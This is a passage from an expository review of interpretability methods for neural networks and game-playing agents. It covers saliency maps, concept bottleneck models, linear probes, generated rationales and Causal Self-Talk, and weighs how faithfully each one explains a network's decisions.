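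To test saliency maps, Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a rebuilt set of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the game state directly. Moving an object this way produces an ordinary frame, whereas blurring or painting over pixels can create images that the game would never show, and a network's response to these may mean little.

In Breakout, researchers slid the whole wall sideways, including the tunnel. An agent that had learned to recognise tunnels should have produced similar saliency maps wherever the tunnel was. Instead, the tunnel became fainter on the map when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the wall did not restore the original pattern, so the tunnel's brightness had depended largely on its location.

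In Amidar, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or making it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, by a different amount in each case, but the score's brightness on the maps hardly changed. The correlation between the two changes ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The score did affect the agent's play, as the maps suggested, but the maps showed almost nothing about how it did so.

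Enemies seemed to brighten as they approached, which suggested the last hypothesis, that the agent watched for nearby enemies. Measurements over 1,000 frames did not support a link between closeness and brightness. For the five enemies, the correlation between distance and brightness ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. When the experimenters moved the enemies, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.04.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. Their study covers two games and one training method, and it is stronger evidence against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. If a network responds to bricks in one part of the screen and has no general representation of a tunnel, its map should change when the wall moves. The Breakout maps may therefore have been accurate about the network even if the interpretation "it aims at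 tunnels" was false.

### What later work established

Later work has qualified Adebayo and colleagues' findings about particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the scrambling test depend on the images used. It used images with two objects, only one of which determined the correct label, so that the right area to highlight was clear. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test and did as well as plain gradients. The warning against judging maps by eye still applies. Passing a scrambling test also proves little, since a map can change when the network is scrambled and still misrepresent how the network works.

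*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers still typically make saliency maps for one agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye. They can't check a map against the true reasons for a trained network's decisions, because nobody knows those reasons. Some researchers have instead compared maps with records of where human players look. A match makes a map plausible, but the network may work quite differently from a person.

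Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) responded in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* by building a system whose workings are fully known. They recreated the Atari console in software that supports gradient methods, and its memory and screen output exactly matched those of an existing emulator for all 64 games tested. Researchers can apply an explainer to the console and check its answer against the actual program. So far, Maier and colleagues have done this only informally, by tracing how the joystick affects the screen. Only the console is transparent, so researchers still don't know why an agent trained to play on it acts as it does.

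The most general result is mathematical and concerns SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two widely used attribution methods. Both compare an input with a baseline, such as typical training examples or a black image, and divide the difference in output among the input's features, so that the scores add up to the whole difference. These scores do not always show how the output would respond to a small change in the input. Suppose a policy's only input is the distance to the nearest ghost, and it flees with a probability of 0.8 at distance 5 and 0.5 at the baseline distance of 20. The distance then scores 0.3 whether the probability rises, falls or stays flat around distance 5, so the score cannot be used to predict how that probability would change if the ghost came one step closer.

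In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this problem extends to every method whose scores add up in this way and which treats features separately when the model does. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, such a method cannot be guaranteed to beat random guessing at predicting how a model will respond to a changed feature. This is a worst-case result, so the methods may still work for a particular network, and they do work for simple linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in practice on eight standard datasets. They suggest instead deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times on inputs changed in that respect.

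### Agents that test their own drafts

A language model can automate such checks. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents FAX, a system in which a language model explains the decisions of a separate game-playing policy. The model first calls tools such as SHAP and drafts an answer to the user's question. It then breaks the draft into individual claims and tests the doubtful ones on the policy itself.

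For example, a draft might state that the policy made a stone pickaxe because it was seeking iron. The language model can delete the iron from the game state and run the policy again. If the policy still makes the pickaxe, the result refutes the claim, and FAX removes or rewrites it. FAX keeps claims that pass a test and omits or hedges those that remain unsettled. FAX allows up to three tool calls per claim.

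Kim and colleagues tested FAX in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, on policies trained to have different priorities. One sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters, so general knowledge of the game was not enough to explain a decision. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a question such as "When will the model sleep?" They used the same language model that FAX runs on to derive five predictions from each explanation. Each prediction specifies a change to the game state and the action that should follow. The software makes the change and runs the policy, and the explanation's score is the share of correct predictions. This score measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps someone predict behaviour on altered inputs.

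| System | Share of correct predictions | Tokens (word fragments) per question |
|---|---|---|
| FAX | 0.46 | 38,663 |
| Raw tool outputs, no language model | 0.20 | None |
| FAX with general reflection in place of tests | 0.18 | Not reported |
| Language model using tools freely | 0.18 | 5,958 |
| FAX without the testing stage | 0.17 | 14,855 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 506 |

All the systems with a language model scored at least 0.96 for fluency, so the quality of the writing did not reveal the difference in accuracy. Asking the model to reflect on its draft made almost no difference. When Kim and colleagues started from identical drafts, testing the claims did better than reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

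However, the scoring may favour FAX. The benchmark tests explanations by editing the game state, which is also how FAX checks its claims. An explanation that reports a few simple test results may also lead to easier predictions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this. They did not test whether the explanations help people, and they did not give a rival system the same number of extra runs of the policy. Even with these possible advantages, more than half of FAX's predictions were wrong.

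On three older benchmarks about diabetes, credit and reoffending, FAX scored 0.70, while a language model with no tools scored 0.74. The language model could apparently use general knowledge about diabetes to guess what a diabetes classifier would do. When Kim and colleagues retrained the classifiers without their most important feature, the language model's score fell, while FAX's stayed about the same at 0.71. A high score on a familiar subject is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes the model being explained.

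### The price of working from outside

These methods do not change the base system and require no human labour, but they can require a lot of computation. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one decision by a large image classifier.

Their main limitation is the fixed form of the explanation. A person has to explain how an attribution method's scores fit together, as the Breakout researchers did with their tunnels. Some of the methods in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) add text to the maps, and FAX writes full answers. However, FAX was tested under favourable conditions. The Crafter policies have no memory, and their input is 104 named features of the current state, which the language model can edit as easily as Debrief edits TacAir-Soar's attributes. An agent with a memory may act on information that is no longer in its input, and editing the input cannot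 change that information.

Researchers can instead trace by hand which activations in the network affect which others, until they identify a circuit, a small group of connected activations that does a recognisable job. At best this reveals the real causes, but Roy and colleagues object that many hours of work often explain only a handful of circuits in a single network. Newer tools such as sparse autoencoders, which split activations into parts that are easier to label, reduce the labour. Careful tracing can also mislead. Maier and colleagues recall a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor whose design was fully known. Even with unlimited data, the methods produced patterns that looked meaningful but did not recover how the chip was organised.

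## Concept bottleneck models: networks forced to use readable concepts

Tracing circuits by hand is slow because nobody decides in advance what each activation in a network will stand for. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) decided this before training. Their networks first predict a list of named concepts, then compute the answer from that list alone, much as the delivery robot with the checklist would choose its turn.

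One of these networks grades arthritis in knee X-rays. It scores ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and calculates the grade from those scores. A radiologist who disagrees with the score for bone spurs can overwrite it and get a new grade.

### Two functions and how to train them

A concept bottleneck model has the form *ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)). The function *g* turns the input *x*, such as an X-ray, into concept scores, and *f* turns the scores into the answer *ŷ*. A developer can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one activation per concept and adding a training penalty for the difference between each activation and its concept label. Training examples therefore need concept labels as well as answers, but the finished model needs only the input.

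Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes:

- In independent training, *g* learns to predict the concepts from the images, while *f* separately learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
- In sequential training, *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s imperfect scores.
- In joint training, both learn together, and training minimises the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

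The developer chooses λ. When it is close to zero, the labels have almost no influence and the result is an ordinary network.

### X-rays and birds

The X-ray experiment used 36,369 images, graded from 0 to 3 for severity. A second experiment used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as whether the wing is black. The X-ray errors below are measured in grade points using root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large mistakes extra weight.

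| Model | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training data. On birds, the joint model was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, and the other two were more than 6 points less accurate.

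Software imitated a radiologist's corrections by replacing some of the model's scores with the true labels. Correcting two concepts reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird identification also improved substantially, but only after the software corrected several groups of concepts. No radiologists or birdwatchers took part, and the bird results assume a corrector who never makes a mistake.

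### Is such a model faithful by design?

The wiring guarantees part of the faithfulness that Roy and colleagues attribute to such networks. Because *f* has no other input, changing a concept score can change the answer, which was impossible with the delivery robot's disconnected screen. But the wiring does not guarantee that the answer will change in the way the concept's name suggests. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint X-ray model with λ at only 0.01, replacing its scores with the true values made the grades slightly less accurate, so the scores evidently did not represent the concepts they were named after.

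A common cause is leakage, in which a concept score carries information that its label does not name. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true labels are the same for both animals. But *g* might score fur slightly above tail for every cat and tail slightly above fur for every dog. *f* can then identify the animal by comparing the two scores, while a user would see only that it has fur and a tail.

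Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training X-ray models with a single concept each. A single concept should predict the grade poorly, and using its true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they achieved with all ten concepts, so most of the information about the grade was passing through a single score, regardless of which concept it was supposed to represent. Independent models had errors between 0.58 and 0.79, much closer to those from the true concepts.

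Leakage can occur even if *g* is trained without the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained *g* to recognise handwritten fours and fives, using images that contained neither. The correct label was always "no", which gives no information about whether a digit is odd or even. Yet *f*, trained on *g*'s scores, distinguished odd digits from even ones with 69 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing. A score depends on how far an image is from counting as a four, so it carries some information about which other digit the image shows.

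### Stopping the leak, or living with it

The obvious remedy is to round each score to yes or no before *f* receives it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested this by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, which made the labels useless for identifying anything. Accuracy fell to chance or near it in models with rounded concepts, as it should. A "label-free" model, which is designed to work without human concept labels, remained almost as accurate as before, so its accuracy had little to do with the named concepts.

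Rounding reduced accuracy in the bird experiments of Havasi and colleagues, where the best leaky model identified 82.7 per cent of birds and the rounded one 79.5 per cent. They recovered most of the difference by predicting the concepts one at a time and basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones, so that the model could learn, for example, that fur and scales don't go together. This raised accuracy to 81.7 per cent. The model also got every concept right for 81.4 per cent of the birds, compared with 47.9 per cent for the best leaky model. However, the method slowed training on a set of hospital records, where each pass through the data took 173 seconds instead of 24.

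None of this helps if the list omits something the task requires. Havasi and colleagues therefore added a side channel of unnamed concepts, which the user can switch off when an answer has to rest on the named ones. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable. With only 22 bird concepts, a model with almost no leakage identified 47.6 per cent of birds, while one with 500 extra unnamed activations identified 73.3 per cent and still responded well to corrections. Training for the second model also penalised wrong answers when *f* was given the true concepts, which encourages *f* to use the named scores as intended. For a typical species, about four of its five most heavily weighted inputs were the same as in the model with almost no leakage.

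Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that there is little reason to prefer the less accurate model, since an incomplete list of concepts gives only a partial explanation either way. That is reasonable for someone who mainly wants correct answers and the ability to adjust them, but the two models differ in faithfulness. Twenty-two yes-or-no concepts may describe a bird poorly, but if *f* receives nothing else, they are a complete account of what its answer depended on. In the leaky model, unnamed activations that the user cannot read made a difference of 26 percentage points.

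Leakage scores also need careful reading, because a model can avoid leakage by not using its explanation at all. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found almost no leakage in one of them, because that design predicts the answer from the image and not from the concepts.

### Agents and language models

An agent that learns by trial and error may encounter millions of situations during training, and the usual method requires concept labels for all of them. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of labels to 500 or fewer in three simple environments and 5,000 or fewer in the Atari games Pong and Boxing. It trains several concept predictors and requests labels for the situations on which their predictions differ most. It then holds *g* fixed while the policy learns, and repeats the process with situations that the improved policy encounters.

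Ye and colleagues report no loss of performance, but they compared their agent with one that received the true concepts directly. This shows that the agent can manage with few labels, but it doesn't rule out that the bottleneck itself reduces performance. The labels also came from the games' code and memory, a source that a robot in a real corridor doesn't have. Labels from the language model GPT-4o were good enough in only some of the environments.

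Someone must also choose the concepts. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) automates this choice by searching a prepared list for concepts that separate situations calling for different actions. A policy restricted to the chosen concepts must treat situations with the same concept values alike. If an action's expected long-term reward differs by at most ε between any two such situations, the best restricted policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in expected reward, where γ is the weight the agent gives to each future step relative to the one before. With a typical γ of 0.99, this limit is 20,000ε, so the guarantee is useful only when ε is very small.

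In experiments with CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, Raman and colleagues scaled rewards from 0 to 100. With two concepts, the agent scored at most 38, however accurate the predictions were. With three concepts predicted at 95 per cent accuracy, it scored 77, but at 85 per cent accuracy it scored at most 43, however many concepts it had. In a grid-world game, 95 per cent accuracy was enough for a score of 93, but in Pong and a simulation of insulin dosing it was not enough for near-optimal performance.

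*Prism* (2026) found no measurable loss from adding a bottleneck to agents that play the board game Go. Its tests also confirmed that the bottleneck mattered. The agent won every game against the program GnuGo, but its win rate fell to 51.8 per cent when random moves replaced those associated with one concept. An agent that always moves at random did about as well, so GnuGo was not a demanding opponent. The concept is named C16, and someone has to interpret it before it means anything to a Go player.

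For language models, *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) put the bottleneck in a reward model, which predicts which of two responses people will prefer. The concepts are qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and the method reduces labelling work by requesting the labels likely to be most informative. The concepts explain the reward model's predictions, not the language model that wrote the responses. Predictive Concept Decoders, a later method, put a sparse concept bottleneck in a separate model that explains the language model and leaves it unchanged.

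### Training a network to match a causal model

A concept bottleneck specifies which quantities the network must compute but lets *f* combine them in any way. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a method, interchange intervention training, that also specifies how the quantities should affect the answer. The designer writes a small causal model, such as a program with named variables, and assigns a group of the network's activations to each variable. Training then runs the network on two inputs, copies one group of activations from the second run into the first, and lets the first run finish. The network's target is the program's output after the same swap.

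One of their examples is a tiny network that decides whether two statements are both true. It computes two numbers, one assigned to each statement, and outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1:

| True statements | First number | Second number | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | True |
| First only | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | False |
| Second only | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | False |
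| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

Every output is correct. But if we put the first number from the "first only" run into the "second only" run, the program has two true statements and outputs "true", while the network's total is 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, so it outputs "false". The network's output differs from the program's on 6 of the 32 possible swaps, an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25 per cent. A single training update raised this to 100 per cent without changing any of the ordinary outputs.

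A harder task used four handwritten digits in a square, where the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The test images put certain digits in positions where they never appeared in training, such as a 2 at the top right. An ordinary network scored 99.1 per cent on the training images and 0 per cent on the test. Training it so that a decoder could read all four digits from its activations still gave 0 per cent on the test. Interchange intervention training gave 93.9 per cent, and the network's output matched the program's on 94.9 per cent of swaps in the test.

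Much of the benefit came from swaps between different positions, which in effect gave the network the combinations missing from its training data. Without these swaps, the test score was 0.09 per cent. Pasting digits into new positions in the images instead gave 90.9 per cent, so the new method's advantage in accuracy was small. Its advantage in faithfulness was clearer in a third task, on the logical relation between two sentences. There, extra training examples produced very accurate answers but very low agreement on swaps, while the new method brought both accuracy and agreement close to 100 per cent.

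The designer must know a suitable causal model beforehand and guess where in the network to put it. In the digit task, Geiger and colleagues found that assigning the variables to layers near the output did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which used the method for people with type 1 diabetes, also notes that results can depend on the assignment.

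### Does structure hurt performance?

Roy and colleagues warned that readable structure hurts performance, but in these experiments it did so only when the concepts were incomplete or hard to predict, as in CartPole and the experiment with 22 bird concepts. X-ray grading was a favourable case because radiologists use the same ten features to assign the grade. Readable structure can also improve performance. Koh and colleagues trained networks on images that placed each bird species on a particular kind of background, then changed the backgrounds. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2 per cent. The bottleneck did better because many species share a concept such as a black wing, so the concept is less closely tied to any one background.

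The stronger objections concern the other criteria. Even a bottleneck that doesn't reduce accuracy interferes with the base system, because developers have to retrain the network around it. They must also know the right concepts in advance and pay for labels, which limits scalability. The explanation can only be a list of those concepts. The method therefore suits X-ray grading much better than an office robot, which might encounter anything from a wet floor to a fire drill.

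Developers who want to leave a network unchanged can try to read the concepts from its activations. When Koh and colleagues did this with a simple decoder, it got 9.3 per cent of the bird concepts wrong, compared with about 3 per cent for the bottleneck models.

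## Decoders that read an agent's internal state

Engineers train a decoder like the one behind the delivery robot's screen on saved internal states, each paired with a fact they know was true at that moment. They might save *m* ten thousand times and note each time whether a trolley was on the right. The decoder learns to predict the fact from the state. It can then report trolleys during ordinary deliveries, when nobody is recording where they are.

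Researchers usually call a small decoder a probe. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no fact, the probability of "yes" is σ(*w*·*m* + *b*), where *w* is the list of weights, *m* is the list of activations, *b* is a constant, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 2, for example, gives a probability of 0.88. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Alain and Bengio used linear probes in an influential early study to compare the layers of a network.

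Engineers can train the decoder without changing the base system by blocking the gradient at *m*. The gradient shows how the error would change with each adjustable number, and training uses it to adjust those numbers. Because *m* comes from the base system, the gradient calculation would normally continue into that system, and training would adjust its numbers too, making *m* easier to decode. With the gradient blocked, training treats the saved states as fixed data, and the robot drives exactly as before. Roy and colleagues point out that developers often leave the gradient unblocked on purpose, because it can help the base system learn useful representations.

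A decoder does well on every criterion except faithfulness if its gradient is blocked from reaching the base system. Engineers choose labels that users understand, which can be categories, maps or sentences. Some recent decoders are full language models. Training is automatic and does not change the base system. The main difficulty is getting the labels, which can be generated automatically in a simulator but not in a real office.

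### Information present and information used

The robot's screen could correctly report a trolley while the policy was responding to the lobby lights. A probe's accuracy cannot reveal such a mismatch, for reasons that a smaller example shows.

Suppose the robot's state consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*. Both are +1 when the door it needs is on the right and −1 when the door is on the left. The policy turns right if *a* is positive and left if *a* is negative, and it ignores *b*. Engineers train a probe on *b*, and its reports of the door's position are always correct. They then overwrite one number at a time:

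| Change | *a* | *b* | Probe's report | Robot's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | Door on the right | Right |
| Overwrite *b* | +1 | −1 | Door on the left | Right |
| Overwrite *a* | −1 | +1 | Door on the right | Left |

The probe's output depends on *b*, while the robot's turn depends on *a*. Before the changes, "because the door is on the right" happened to be the true reason for the turn, since *a* also encodes the door. But the probe's perfect record is no evidence for that reason, because it would be just as good if the policy used neither number and always turned right.

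Letting the probe read both numbers doesn't solve this. If it predicts the door's position as *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*, any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect predictions, because *a* and *b* are always equal in the training data, so training doesn't favour the number that the policy uses. Suppose *a* comes from the camera and *b* from a stored floor plan, and builders move the door from the right to the left. The two numbers now differ, and the robot turns left while a probe that relies on *b* still reports a door on the right.

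### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known use of probes on a game-playing agent. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so there was no obvious reason to expect its network to represent the game as people do.

The researchers defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose hand-written formula for evaluating positions includes terms such as king safety and mobility. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Software could therefore label positions from human games automatically, with up to 100,000 training positions per concept.

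They trained a separate linear probe for each concept, at each of the network's 20 main layers and at many points during AlphaZero's training. Each layer has 16,384 activations, enough for a probe to fit accidental patterns, so they penalised large weights. For a numerical concept, they chose the weights *w* and bias *b* to minimise the average of (*w*·*z* + *b* − *c*)² plus λ(Σ|*w*ᵢ| + |*b*|), where *z* is the layer's activations, *c* is the concept's true value and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty pushes most of the weights to zero.

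Probes could predict many of the concepts. Accuracy on numerical concepts was measured by *r*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall score, *r*² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps. Accuracy for many concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. Some concepts remained hard to predict, especially those about pawns. A second training run gave very similar results.

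McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's estimate of the Stockfish score was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out a capture in progress because its search will play out the exchange, but AlphaZero's network has to account for it.

A concept is "present" here if the network has put the information into a form that a linear probe, a simple formula, can read. The board the network receives already contains all the information it computes about a position, much as an encrypted photograph contains everything in the original. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw board, and many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activations. They kept the probes simple because a powerful one might compute the concept itself.

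McGrath and colleagues state that their method measures correlation, not causation. A probe may also have found something that merely accompanies the concept. The usual remedy is an intervention, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. If a threatened queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check, which changes two concepts at once. Researchers could instead edit the activations to test whether the network uses them, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this might push the network into a state unlike any it normally reaches and make its later computations meaningless.

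### Testing use by taking information away

Research on language had already shown that a network can contain information it does not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help them with the task. Others saw the same number of sentences in mixed tenses. The researchers then trained probes to tell past from present tense, where guessing would be right half the time. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8 per cent accurate after past-tense training and 82.9 per cent accurate after mixed-tense training. Across four types, the largest difference was two percentage points.

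Much of the tense information came from word representations inherited from earlier training on other text. Without these, probe accuracy fell to between 61 and 64 per cent, but it was still about the same whether or not tense could help with the task. In a further test, networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance even though it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this useless information.

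In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an early language model that predicts words in a sentence, uses the properties that probes can decode from its activations. To remove a property such as part of speech, they trained a linear probe to predict it, then deleted from the activations the directions (weighted combinations of activations) that the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do meaningfully better than always guessing the most common answer. If BERT had been using the property, its word predictions should now be worse.

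Deleting any direction might make BERT's predictions worse, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly before any deletion. The figures below are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct after removing the property | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
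| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name, such as a person or place | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find the start and end of phrases quite accurately, but removing that information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information was very harmful. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because removing them required deleting 738 directions, and deleting 738 random directions was almost as harmful. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with importance, although six is a small sample.

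These results apply to BERT's last layer and to sentences in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and this information mattered most in the middle layers. A network can therefore use a property in some layers but not in others. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and it may delete related properties. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving BERT the removed property as an extra input and retraining its final step. Accuracy recovered in most cases, but not fully for grammatical relations.

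### Rewriting an agent's plans

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, linear probes predicted whether the agent would later step there, and from which direction. Other probes predicted where it would push the boxes. Together, the predictions looked like a route plan that the agent extended and corrected over time.

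To find out whether the agent followed this plan, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the weights that a probe used to recognise "will never step here" to the agent's activations for squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the direction that led onto the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 28 to 34 per cent when they added random numbers of similar size. Redirecting a box succeeded less often, in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, but still much more often than with random numbers.

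Experimenters used the probes' weights both to read the agent's plan and to change it by editing the agent's internal state. This showed that the probes had found something the agent used, which the AlphaZero study did not test. The evidence comes from specially designed levels of one game. Changing only the probe's output would not have affected the agent.

Even information that a network uses may not explain what it finally does. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program trained in the same way as AlphaZero. They trained a probe that predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line, and confirmed with interventions that Leela's choice of move depended on such information. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The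 Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the winning move but its final layer chose another.

Probes could still read the winning line in these puzzles, and interventions showed that it still raised the probability of the right move. But the later layers favoured safe play, and most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the activations away from safe play, Leela found the right move in 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. A decoder asked about the original move might have reported a sacrifice when Leela had played a quiet move. It would have described the plan accurately but given the wrong reason for the move.

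Similar gaps exist in newer language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that detects whether Google's Gemma-2-9B model is processing a true statement. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, then ranked the features by their importance to the probe and by their effect on the model's answers. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features important to both changed up to 27 per cent of the answers, while removing features important only to the probe changed 6 per cent. On statements not used to choose the features, the gap was narrower, at 12.2 against 8.5 per cent. The probe therefore relied partly on features that affected the answers, but its largest weights did not reliably identify them.

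### Frogger and the players' spoken reasons

Unlike chess concepts and tense, the reason behind a network's move has no known correct label. One alternative is to train on human explanations, as with the generator that imitated couriers. *Rationalization* (2017) proposed explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it, and Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues trained such a system on real speech in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019).

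One study used Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping between logs. Sixty people played a version that paused for ten seconds after each move so they could explain it aloud. Speech recognition transcribed the explanations, and the players could correct the text. This produced more than 2,000 pairs of moves and explanations. A neural network of the kind used for translation then learned to turn a description of the board, the latest move and the number of lives left into a sentence explaining the move. For a move to the right, one version produced a sentence about avoiding cars to the left and in front.

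One version of the generator, "focused-view", received only the 7-by-7 block of squares around the frog, and the other, "complete-view", received the whole board. In the first user study, 128 people watched videos of five moves. Each move came with three explanations: a generated one, the human one that three researchers judged best, and one picked at random from the players' explanations. Participants rated each explanation on whether it inspired confidence in the frog's ability, seemed human, justified the move and helped them understand it. Both generators scored significantly higher than the randomly picked explanations on all four questions, but lower than the best human ones.

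In a second study, 65 people compared the two generators. The complete-view explanations gave 48 people more confidence in the agent, and the focused-view explanations did so for 15. People also preferred the complete-view explanations, by 46 to 17, for a robot that had made a mistake. Many thought the longer explanations showed better planning. One participant said knowing the agent's plans would make it possible to catch mistakes before they happened.

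But the agent had no plans, because the moves in the videos came from human players. The researchers fed these moves to the generators, which wrote reasons for them without access to what the players were thinking. The apparent difference in foresight came from how much of the board each generator could see.

The ratings would be no more informative with a real agent. Suppose two agents make the same move in the same position, one to avoid a car and the other because it always moves right after moving up. The generator receives the same input in both cases, so it produces the same sentence, and users have no reason to rate it differently. Yet the sentence can be faithful to at most one of the agents. Users could even prefer the wrong explanation. Ehsan and colleagues found that an agent could learn to play Frogger well while seeing only a small area around the frog. Most participants preferred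 complete-view explanations, but a complete-view explanation of that agent's move might mention a log that the agent could not see.

Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations do not necessarily reveal how an agent makes decisions. They wanted quick explanations that non-experts would find natural, and the studies are reasonable evidence that they succeeded. An ordinary decoder at least has to read the agent's internal state, so it can reveal what information the agent has.

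## Causal Self-Talk: an agent trained to depend on its own explanations

An ordinary decoder reads an agent's internal state, but its output cannot affect what the agent does. Roy and colleagues designed Causal Self-Talk (CST) to change this. A CST agent's decoder produces short messages about the agent's surroundings, and the agent receives each message as an input one step later. Training sometimes erases the agent's memory and leaves it only the latest message to act on. The agent therefore has to learn to use the messages, which people can also read as explanations.

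The experiments took place in a simulated building where the agent looked for ducks with particular names. When the experimenters inserted a false message about a duck's location, a CST agent was much more likely than an agent with an ordinary decoder to go where the message indicated. But the experimenters also erased the agent's memory in these tests, so the results don't show how much the agent depends on its messages when its memory is intact.

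### The argument for feeding explanations back

Roy and colleagues derive the design from their five criteria. A network's activations are neither grounded nor flexible, and forcing the network to compute with readable concepts would interfere with it. Developers therefore need a separate, readable model of the agent.

Writing this model by hand for every new network would not scale, so the system has to learn it. Causal faithfulness also requires a path from the model back to the agent. Because the model and the agent are both learned, nobody knows in advance how a change in one should affect the other, so the system has to learn that too. According to Roy and colleagues, the most direct way to do this is to give the model's output to the agent as an input.

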